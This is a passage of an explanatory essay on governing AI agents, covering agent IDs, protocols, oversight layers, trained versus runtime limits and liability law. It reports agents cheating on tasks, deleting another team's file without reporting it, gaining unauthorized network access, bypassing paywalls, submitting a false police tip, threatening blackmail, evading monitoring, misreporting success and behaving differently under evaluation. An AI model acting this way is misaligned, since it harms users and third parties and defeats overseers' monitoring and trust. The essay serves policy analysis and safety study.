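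The certifier may be the weakest part. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified. Even an honest certifier can't verify everything, since nobody knows how to show that an agent will never break a given safety rule. Certificates are easier to believe when they cover a narrow fact, such as an agent's list of tools.

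An *agent ID* would bring this information together. It consists of a unique identifier for an instance, with optional links to its certificates and to the person behind it. If an agent split a fraud among several sub-agents that each contacted a different shop, the ID could connect events that look unrelated in each shop's records. Ordinary login tokens can't do this because each works with only one service. But a shop that also serves traditional programs can't easily demand an ID from every visitor, since those programs have none. Attackers could also steal IDs, and a leaked log of the services an agent uses would show them where to plant commands for it.

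### Separate lanes and human review

An *agent channel* is a separate interface for agents. Yangtze, for example, could keep its website for people and offer agents an API with its own rules and monitoring. If a malicious prompt began copying itself from agent to agent, Yangtze could close the API and keep selling to people. An API also gives an attacker fewer places to hide commands than a web page does, though the text it returns could still contain them.

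The shop has to build the channel, and agents have to use it. The channel does little if agents can pass as people on the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents with faster responses and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that this might work only for a while, because agents would soon be able to use ordinary websites. That warning looks justified. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that agents were accessing customer accounts and attempting transactions in breach of the banks' policies.

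An *oversight layer* monitors an agent's actions and lets someone approve, change or refuse them, as in Besanson's €50,000 check. Any party that deals with the agent could run one, including a manager whose employees use agents.

The main risk is that reviewers stop reading the requests. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which a thief sends approval requests until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks too often may teach its user to click "allow" without thinking. Chan and colleagues also doubt that the market will provide enough oversight. A company that earns money when agents buy things or view advertisements has little reason to help users restrict those activities.

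### Reports and rollbacks

The developer of one agent may never see what that agent's messages did to another company's agent. *Incident reporting* would let people and agents who witness a problem report it to someone who can investigate, warn others or demand a fix. No intermediary can watch agents that people run on their own computers, so reports from those who interact with these agents can help reveal problems.

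A reporting system needs an organization that commits to acting on the reports. It also needs companies that are willing to admit mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to reduce companies' fear of bad publicity. Attackers could flood the system with convincing false reports, and investigators may be unable to trace an anonymous agent even when a report about it is true.

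The US government has taken a small step in this direction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for cases where an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. They include coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

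A *rollback* undoes what an agent has done by reversing a payment or restoring a system to an earlier state. It requires a request and usually some evidence that something went wrong. Marla's chargeback is an example. Chan and colleagues imagine extending rollbacks to contracts between agents, so that a sale becomes void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

An AI agent's action can be rolled back only if the party that has to undo it cooperates, and that party often has reason not to. A shop, for example, can't predict its sales if customers' agents keep canceling orders. Governments may have to require rollbacks, as US federal law already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

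Rollbacks can't undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot. Chan and colleagues say a rollback might help with leaked information, which seems optimistic, since nobody can make the recipient forget it. Easy rollbacks can also make people careless. If Marla could always get her money back, she would have less reason to check what Orion buys, and Orion's developer would have less reason to improve it. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with a premium or a deductible that leaves users with part of the cost.

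### What exists in late 2026

The most developed shared infrastructure is the set of protocols for connecting agents, but these identify the responsible person only weakly. *Law at the Speed of AI* surveys their state as of autumn 2026. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and its specification was last revised in July 2026. When an agent connects to a tool through MCP's optional authorization system, it presents a token showing that a user agreed to certain kinds of access. The token identifies the user only as an account, which may not be traceable to a legal person. If the agent passes part of its task to a second agent, and that agent passes part to a third, MCP offers no ready way to withdraw permission from the whole chain.

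Google created the Agent2Agent Protocol. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, released version 1.0 in March 2026. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its name, skills and security requirements. The operator can digitally sign the card so that others can detect a forged or altered one, but the standard doesn't require a signature.

Web Bot Auth applies digital signatures to ordinary web traffic. An agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. A website can then check that the request came from that operator, which is more reliable than trusting the name a program gives for itself. The signature doesn't show which customer the agent is serving or what that customer wanted.

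For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closer to what Yangtze needs. Version 0.2 of its specification lets a user authorize an agent's purchase in a form that others can verify. The shop would then have evidence that Marla approved the phonograph purchase, not just that somebody had her card details.

Companies were slow to adopt agents, let alone common rules for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, in which 2 percent of 1,500 large organizations had fully scaled their use of agents. That figure is probably out of date. In the same survey, Capgemini also found that trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43 to 27 percent in a year, which suggests that better models alone don't create confidence.

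NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage than the protocols. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper, consists mostly of questions, such as what information an agent's identity must contain and how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference announcement, the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November NIST's cybersecurity center was still inviting comments and had published a summary of those it had received.

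The project may eventually produce a practical guide, but it focuses on agents inside organizations, where the operator can control and observe them. The initial effort by Booth and colleagues excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it does not cover cases like Orion's visit to Yangtze.

Some of NIST's advice is already useful. In an August post, NIST warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which can leave a service unable to tell the agent from the person. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, which should be tied to the user's identity, short-lived and narrow in scope. In September NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines for protecting access tokens from misuse. These measures work well inside a company, which can forbid employees to share passwords with agents. A shop has no such control over Marla, and NIST notes that work on tying consumers'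 agents to their identities is still at an early stage.

### Access and authority

Even a perfectly identified agent may do something it has no right to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a deployer's own runtime rules can determine which resources an agent can reach, but don't establish the authority under which it acts. It calls this problem the "legal attribution gap".

In its main example, an agent called Alice makes payments for a bank, and another called Bob manages money for one of the bank's corporate customers. Bob sends a payment instruction, the bank's system accepts Bob's credentials, and Alice pays. Suppose the customer's internal policy allows Bob to pay only existing suppliers, and this payment goes to a new one. The policy is in a document that neither agent reads. If the amount is below the technical limits, every check succeeds and the money leaves the account, although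 the customer never gave Bob permission to make the payment.

A valid token does not establish for whom the agent acted, whether that person or company had authority and properly delegated it, or whether they had the legal capacity to act. It also does not establish what rights and obligations followed, whether anyone can enforce them, or who pays for any loss.

The proposed remedy, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register every agent under a responsible legal person. Contracts and policies would be written both as ordinary text and as linked conditions a program can test. Before each governed action, software called a "legal interlock" would check the conditions and allow the action, refuse it, escalate it to a person or forward it elsewhere for a decision. In the example, Bob's instruction would fail because the payee isn't on the list of existing suppliers.

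The distinction between access and authority is sound, and it shows a weakness in identity binding, which can establish whose agent Bob is without establishing what Bob may do. But the example overstates the need for an entirely new system. The bank and its customer already have a contract, and they could agree to add a list of approved payees to the payment software, much as Orion's operator did with sellers. Existing law also covers human agents who exceed their authority. A company may be bound by an employee's act if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee had permission.

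*Law at the Speed of AI* answers that courts work too slowly for large numbers of agents acting at machine speed. This argument is stronger for dealings between strangers, who have no contract to consult and no shared software to adjust. Legal uncertainty is already affecting business there. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorize. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it is unclear whether an agent's actions can create binding obligations for its user.

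AULA would not remove this uncertainty by itself. A register can record who has accepted responsibility, but a legislature or court still has to decide whether that settles liability. Someone also has to translate each policy into conditions, with the same risk of error as in Besanson's reading of Article 14. When the paper appeared, there was no evidence yet that AULA works, and simulations comparing it with existing controls were still under way.

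Adoption is another difficulty. Any company could start refusing unregistered agents now, as *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends, but the first to do so would turn away nearly every agent. Someone could also run an unregistered copy of an open-weight model on private hardware, and the system would limit that copy only when a counterparty refused to deal with it.

### Who holds the records and owns the protocols

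An agent ID helps investigators by connecting actions across different companies, but those connections also threaten privacy. Marla's pharmacy, bookshop and bank each know a little about her, and a shared identifier could let somebody combine their records into a detailed account of her life. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. It is probably justified for a bank transfer but probably not for a search for information about an illness.

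Hiding the responsible person's name from counterparties reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. AULA's public register would omit the name, and the intermediary that Chan and colleagues describe would release it only when necessary. In both designs, somebody still holds the full records, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. Good logging increases the risk, because the prompts that help explain an agent's mistake may contain the most private information.

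Control over these systems could also end up with a few companies. Two agents can communicate only if they use the same protocol, so each new user of a popular protocol makes it more attractive and rivals harder to establish. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could grow out of existing single sign-on services, such as Google accounts, which people already use to log in to many other companies' websites. This would be convenient for users but would give a company that makes agents a large role in deciding which agents others can identify.

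Owners can also design a protocol to suit their business. A company that depends on advertising might prefer one that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements from other agents. Moving a protocol to a foundation, as happened with Agent2Agent, gives competitors more reason to trust it, though large companies can still influence which version everyone uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and argues that companies building agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them, and that independent registries in each country would be preferable. That would avoid one conflict of interest, but a government with access to the full records could learn a lot about its critics.

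Open protocols also don't oblige anyone to accept an agent. Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or making transactions, and says this protects its customers. Albu notes another possible motive, since US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Amazon, which has its own shopping business to protect, has gone to court over a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. A reliable ID would help such companies recognize both the agents they want to admit and those they want to keep out.

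## How do limits trained into the weights compare with limits at runtime?

A runtime limit, such as a shop refusing an agent's request, leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the agent may make the same request at the next shop. Training changes the model so that it makes fewer such requests, and this has some effect even where nobody has installed a runtime check.

### How training instills a limit

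A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that stage, it will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a recipe for soup. Developers add most limits in later training. One method is *human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training adjusts the first model's weights to favor answers the second model scores highly. Developers can also start from *written principles* and have a model judge answers against them, which takes much less human labor. Anthropic calls the document containing its principles for Claude a constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a line in which Anthropic asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

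With *filtering*, the developer acts earlier and removes text on a dangerous subject before the model learns from it, so the model has little to reveal even if somebody persuades it to try. The choice of text can affect a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models threatened to blackmail people. The company believes this behavior came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

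### Why a trained limit is only a tendency

A runtime check can apply a rule such as "refuse if the total exceeds $500" the same way every time, but nothing in the weights corresponds to that rule. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely across many situations at once, and the model usually picks each word partly at random. Bandara and colleagues call the resulting compliance "probabilistic rather than deterministic". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly describes a safety test as measuring a model's "propensity" to cause or contribute to harm.

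For this reason Lessig's phrase "code is law" fits a trained model poorly. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) gives two reasons for the poor fit in hospital diagnostic software: the output varies even when the input doesn't, and the systems keep changing after release. The second reason applies less to commercial language models, whose weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The first is correct but probably isn't the underlying cause. A developer can turn off most of the randomness so that the model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, but nobody can tell from the weights how it will answer a slightly different prompt.

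Developers and outside testers therefore have to run a model many times and count. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a count of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

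OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. Differences in training probably explain much of this range, although comparing finished models can't separate training from other differences such as size. A company could reduce cheating by a factor of nearly eighty through its choice of model alone. But if the rate were the same in real use, even the best model would cheat 80 times in 10,000 tasks.

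*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. It is reassuring that the models did better in real work, but a trained limit is hard to measure if it depends on what the model takes a situation to be about. Counts from real use avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success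 in about 2 percent.

Instructions at runtime can change how often a model misbehaves without reliably preventing it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity exercises. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts than without them.

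### Cases that no rule-writer foresaw

The lack of a fixed line is also the main advantage of training. A rule about who may receive an agent's emails doesn't stop misleading ones, but a model with a strong trained tendency toward honesty may decline to write them, even if nothing in its training resembled that product or lie. Similarly, a programmer could have prevented the file deletion in Gray Swan's test by forbidding the agent to delete files that another team is using, but only after thinking of shared storage. A general tendency to check before destroying other people's work would cover that case and many others, although it was evidently too weak in the test.

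Faults in training spread in the same way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other domains. InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, mentions Anthropic's August research, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Unlike a mistake in a spending rule, which affects spending, a mistake in training can show up somewhere that nobody thought to test.

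### Reach, precision and judgment

A trained limit applies in every product built on the model, even those whose makers installed no checks, and it covers conversation as well as tool calls. A runtime check covers only what passes through it, but it works with any model. A $500 cap applies equally to Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the operator can keep it when switching to next year's model.

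Runtime rules are more precise about anything a program can count or look up. Training can't guarantee that a model will hold every order of €50,000 or more. Training also gives all customers the same weights, so a limit designed for teenagers affects toxicologists too, unless the system prompt adjusts it. Training works better than a fixed rule when a limit depends on meaning. A rule can look for the word "poison", but it can't distinguish a murder plot from a parent's question about a child who has swallowed bleach. A classifier often can, but only because it is also a trained model, with its own learned tendencies.

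A trained limit also depends on how the model interprets its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So the model did have a limit against unauthorized attacks, but the limit depended on its belief about whether the attack was authorized, which it almost never checked.

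Two other models did worse on this point. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs.

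A closed network connection doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Somebody still has to decide which connections to close and check that they are closed. But a person can do this in advance and without time pressure, while a trained limit relies on the model's judgment many hours into a task.

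### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Trained limits and runtime limits also differ in how fast a company can change them. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases than those in the September assessment. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own tool for loading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

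Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. A check on the receiving side had worked, but it had not alerted anyone.

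Anthropic attributes most of the reported behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence is useful when an agent reaches a broken link but harmful when it reaches a paywall. A fixed list of forbidden actions won't generally separate these cases, so the problem is a natural one to address through training. Anthropic said it was modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", and developers can't promise much more than that when they train against a tendency.

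Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company did not wait for the new training to take effect. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, adds that access will stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. He also reports that, according to the company, its alignment training (training for acceptable behavior) is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

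Cutting access works immediately and doesn't require anyone to know why the model misbehaved. But it blocks harmless searches along with false tips, and a company that sells a web-browsing agent can't cut its customers' access without withdrawing the product. Runtime limits can also be narrower. In one of the October cases, Claude obtained Georgia vote counts, which are public but normally sold for a fee, without paying or asking anyone. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Anthropic has since added safeguards against similar actions. After the more serious incidents of the summer, the company had already built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks any action it flags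 before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What survives copying and retraining

A copy of the weights includes the trained limits but none of the software around the model, so anyone who steals or downloads one can run it without a classifier, monitoring or a spending cap. They can then remove the trained limits too by retraining the model.

Retraining can easily remove limits that ordinary methods train into the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. The likely reason is that training on human feedback and written principles mostly teaches a model when to withhold information. The information is still in the weights, so retraining only has to undo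 the withholding.

"Deep Ignorance" tested whether filtering training data limits a model more durably than other methods. Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without text that could help someone misuse biology, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining them on such text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence that a limit in the weights can survive deliberate attempts to remove it, but it comes from small models and one subject. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so an open model with unrestricted search may be less limited than it appears.

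Filtering also works only for harms that depend on rare knowledge. A model can analyze private messages for a surveillance program with the same reading skills it needs to summarize a meeting, and no developer can filter those skills out. For such harms, a developer that publishes its weights can't set a limit that is hard to remove. The Gray Swan results add to this concern, since InternetUA lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst for cheating. Whoever deploys these models has to supply the runtime checks.

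### What gets through two layers

Developers who keep control of their weights can use both trained and runtime limits. The usual argument for combining them is that one can prevent failures the other does not. The combination helps less if both kinds of limit fail in the same cases.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmful requests and its training fails on 2 percent of them, so it would comply with 200. A runtime check examines each request and misses 5 percent of harmful ones. If the check's misses are independent of the training's failures, it will miss 10 of the 200, and 0.1 percent of the 10,000 will get through. But if the requests that defeat the training are also hard for the check, and it misses half of them, 100 will get through, or 1 percent.

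| | Missed by the check where training fails (200 requests) | Missed by the check where training holds (9,800 requests) | Total missed by the check | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 10 | 490 | 500 (5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Overlapping failures | 100 | 400 | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) |

The check has the same overall miss rate in both rows, so a developer who knows only that the training fails 2 percent of the time and the check 5 percent can't tell which row applies. The general formula is

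P(request gets through) = P(training fails) × P(check misses, given that training fails).

Multiplying 2 percent by 5 percent is correct only if the second probability is the same as the check's overall miss rate. Let *p* be the rate at which training fails, *q* the overall miss rate of the check, and *ρ* the correlation between the two failures, which is zero when they are unrelated. The formula then becomes

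P(request gets through) = *pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.05, the first term is 0.001 and the square root is about 0.03. Even a correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the result from 0.1 to 1 percent. The worst possible result is 2 percent, which occurs when the check misses everything that training misses and so adds no protection. A negative correlation would lower the result below 0.1 percent, and developers can aim for one by building the check around the model's known failures.

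When both layers judge the same text, they are likely to miss some of the same cases, because a request disguised as harmless may get past both. In the September assessment, for example, Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the monitor, like the model, accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The kind of classifiers Anthropic ships with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. Three cases are too few to measure how often the layers fail together, but they suggest giving the check different information than the model gets, or having it ignore the model's explanations.

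Another reason the network and trained limits failed together in those tests is that a single misconfiguration affected both. It opened the internet connection, and it made the trained limits more likely to fail because the instructions now falsely described a simulation with no internet access.

To learn how often a check misses misbehavior, a developer has to test it on cases where the model has already misbehaved. The UK AI Security Institute does something close to this when it measures cheating in its own evaluations. It compares its automated monitor's results with cheating that people found by hand and estimates how much the monitor misses. This estimate may still make the monitor look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out cheating too subtle for people to notice. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

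The calculation also assumes a fixed mix of requests, each made once, but an attacker can retry. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. At 1 percent, 100 attempts give the same chance. Attackers also learn from their failures and concentrate on requests that get past both layers, so their requests will get through more often than those of ordinary users.

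### Training first or runtime first

For developers with limited time and money, the best reason to put training first is that runtime limits are sometimes absent. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released products, as is standard for such tests, and the network barrier had failed, so only the trained limits were left. Anthropic concludes that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail, and its newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

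But 30 percent is still a lot, and the developer can't easily tell what remains to be fixed. Anthropic saw no sign of misbehavior this severe in its testing before release and found no single cause for it in the training. Gulf News reports Anthropic's claim that it has completely removed an older problem, blackmail, from newer models. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog also notes substantial progress on blackmail, but describes four other kinds of failure, with examples such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

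The argument for putting runtime limits first is that they require less understanding of the model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overreached and deceived. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 25 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But someone has to do that monitoring, and agents that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection. Monitoring can also catch an incident without preventing it, which matters when the first violation does the damage.

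For agents that act through tools, the case for relying first on runtime limits seems stronger. An operator can decide what an agent may reach without predicting how the model will fail, and a fully closed network connection stays closed however the model interprets its situation. The case for trained limits is stronger when the harm lies in the text itself, which runtime limits can do little to prevent, or when the developer publishes the weights, which removes the runtime limits altogether.

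Even where runtime limits come first, training largely determines how many violations they have to catch. If the Gray Swan rates held in practice, 10,000 tasks on Gemini 3.8 Flash would produce 6,280 cases of cheating, and a check that missed 5 percent of them would let 314 through. The same number of tasks on GPT-6.2 Astra would produce 80 cases, of which the check would miss 4, and a person could realistically review every case it caught.

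## What can statute and liability do that architecture cannot?

Trained limits and runtime limits both cost money, and the company that would pay for them often doesn't bear the harm when they are missing. Orion's operator saves some engineering time if it never writes a spending rule, but Marla loses the money when Orion overspends. The law can give the company a reason to add limits by making it pay for harm afterwards, or it can require them in advance.

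### Liability or regulation

Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more about their products than regulators do, which favors liability over regulation. A company that expects to pay for harm will use that knowledge to choose precautions, while a regulator may require the wrong ones. AI developers do know their models better than any government agency, but they may still not understand them well. Anthropic saw no sign in pre-release testing of the severe misbehavior it later found in its models, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company guard against something it doesn't expect.

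Liability deters a firm less when the firm can't pay for the harm it causes, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company's agent has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $60,000 runtime check would remove the risk. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000, so the check is worth buying. But a firm with $2 million in assets expects to lose only 0.01 × $2 million = $20,000, so skipping the check leaves it $40,000 better off on average. Liability gives a firm a financial reason to buy this check only if the firm has more than $6 million to lose.

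Lawyers call a firm "judgment proof" when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that nobody should build. An AI startup could make both mistakes.

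Liability also weakens when victims don't sue. They may not know what harmed them, or they may be unable to trace an agent to its operator. The standard remedy, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If only half of victims sue successfully, courts should award double. This doesn't help if the injurer can't pay double:

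| Firm's assets | Expected payment if victims always sue | If they sue half the time | If they sue half the time and courts double the damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $8 million | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $15 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

A firm buys the $60,000 check only if the figure is above that amount. When half the victims stay silent, none of the three firms buys it, and doubling the damages changes only the richest firm's decision.

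Small harms pose a similar problem. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $5 each, no customer will go to court alone, even if a trivial fix would have prevented the whole loss. Some legal systems let the customers sue together, but that only helps if they notice the overcharge.

It is less clear whether liability or regulation costs less to run. Liability costs little until somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

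By these tests, liability suits harms that are modest and easy to trace, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about an airfare. The case for regulation is stronger when the harm could exceed the company's assets, or when victims couldn't find out who was responsible. Many AI products carry both kinds of risk, so it makes sense to use both approaches. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) reaches the same conclusion for accidents in general, because regulators lack information and liability deters less when injurers can't pay or victims don't sue.

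The form of liability also affects which precautions a firm takes. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Suppose the $60,000 check reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.3 percent instead of removing it. For a firm with $7 million in assets, strict liability makes the check worth 0.7 percent of $7 million, or $49,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the check frees the firm from all liability, which is worth 1 percent of $7 million, or $70,000, so the firm buys it.

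The disadvantage of negligence is that the remaining 0.3 percent risk falls on other people. A careful company pays nothing for that harm, however many agents it runs, so it has too little reason to run fewer. This could matter a lot for software that a company can copy millions of times. A negligence rule would also require courts to decide how much care an agent's operator should take, and they have little experience to go on.

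### Why penalties don't deter software

Agency law also depends on human agents having something to lose. Employers can't spell out every detail of a task, so the law authorizes agents to do what they reasonably believe the employer wants. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who is told only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The employer has to reimburse the cost because the choice was reasonable. An assistant who chartered a plane would probably have to pay for it.

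Human agents who exceed their authority may also become liable for the deal they made or lose pay they have already earned. Disloyal agents may owe punitive damages, and some face criminal charges. Desai and Riedl compare these penalties with the standard account of agents in computer science, which includes none. The threat of prison doesn't deter a program, and a program has no salary for a court to take.

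Reinforcement learning, a training method, gives models low scores for bad answers, but Desai and Riedl warn against treating these scores as anything like pain. Unlike legal penalties, the scores adjust a model's weights during training. A court's judgment may come years after the act and has no effect on the weights unless the developer retrains the model. A model can respond to the *mention* of a penalty, as many did when Kouremetis warned them against cheating, but only as it responds to any other text in its prompt, and no model in those tests stood to lose anything.

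Agency law similarly protects the other side of a deal. If an agent hides that somebody else is the real buyer, the seller can hold the agent to the contract. This gives human agents a reason to say whom they represent, but an AI agent can't owe Yangtze the price of a phonograph. The shop's API can instead refuse the order until the agent identifies the buyer.

Desai and Riedl also say that a program can be made to report to its user with "little room to disobey". This is true of a fixed rule that sends Marla a message after every purchase, but less true of an instruction to the model. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file didn't report it.

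Penalties can't influence the software, so they have to fall on a person or company. Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. If the airline had won, the passenger would have had a claim against a program with no money. Desai and Riedl oppose legal personhood for software partly because companies could use it to escape responsibility.

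### Agents with legal duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would nevertheless place legal duties on AI agents themselves. The agents would have duties but no rights, so they wouldn't be legal persons. The law would also require companies to design agents that refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law, even when users tell them to.

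O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman", which is a loyal agent that obeys the law only when obedience serves its user. A henchman would often behave well. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the operation. If users are liable for what their agents do, a henchman will avoid harms that are easy to detect and trace. But it will still go ahead with a harmful act when the expected penalty is small enough, just as the $2 million firm goes without the check.

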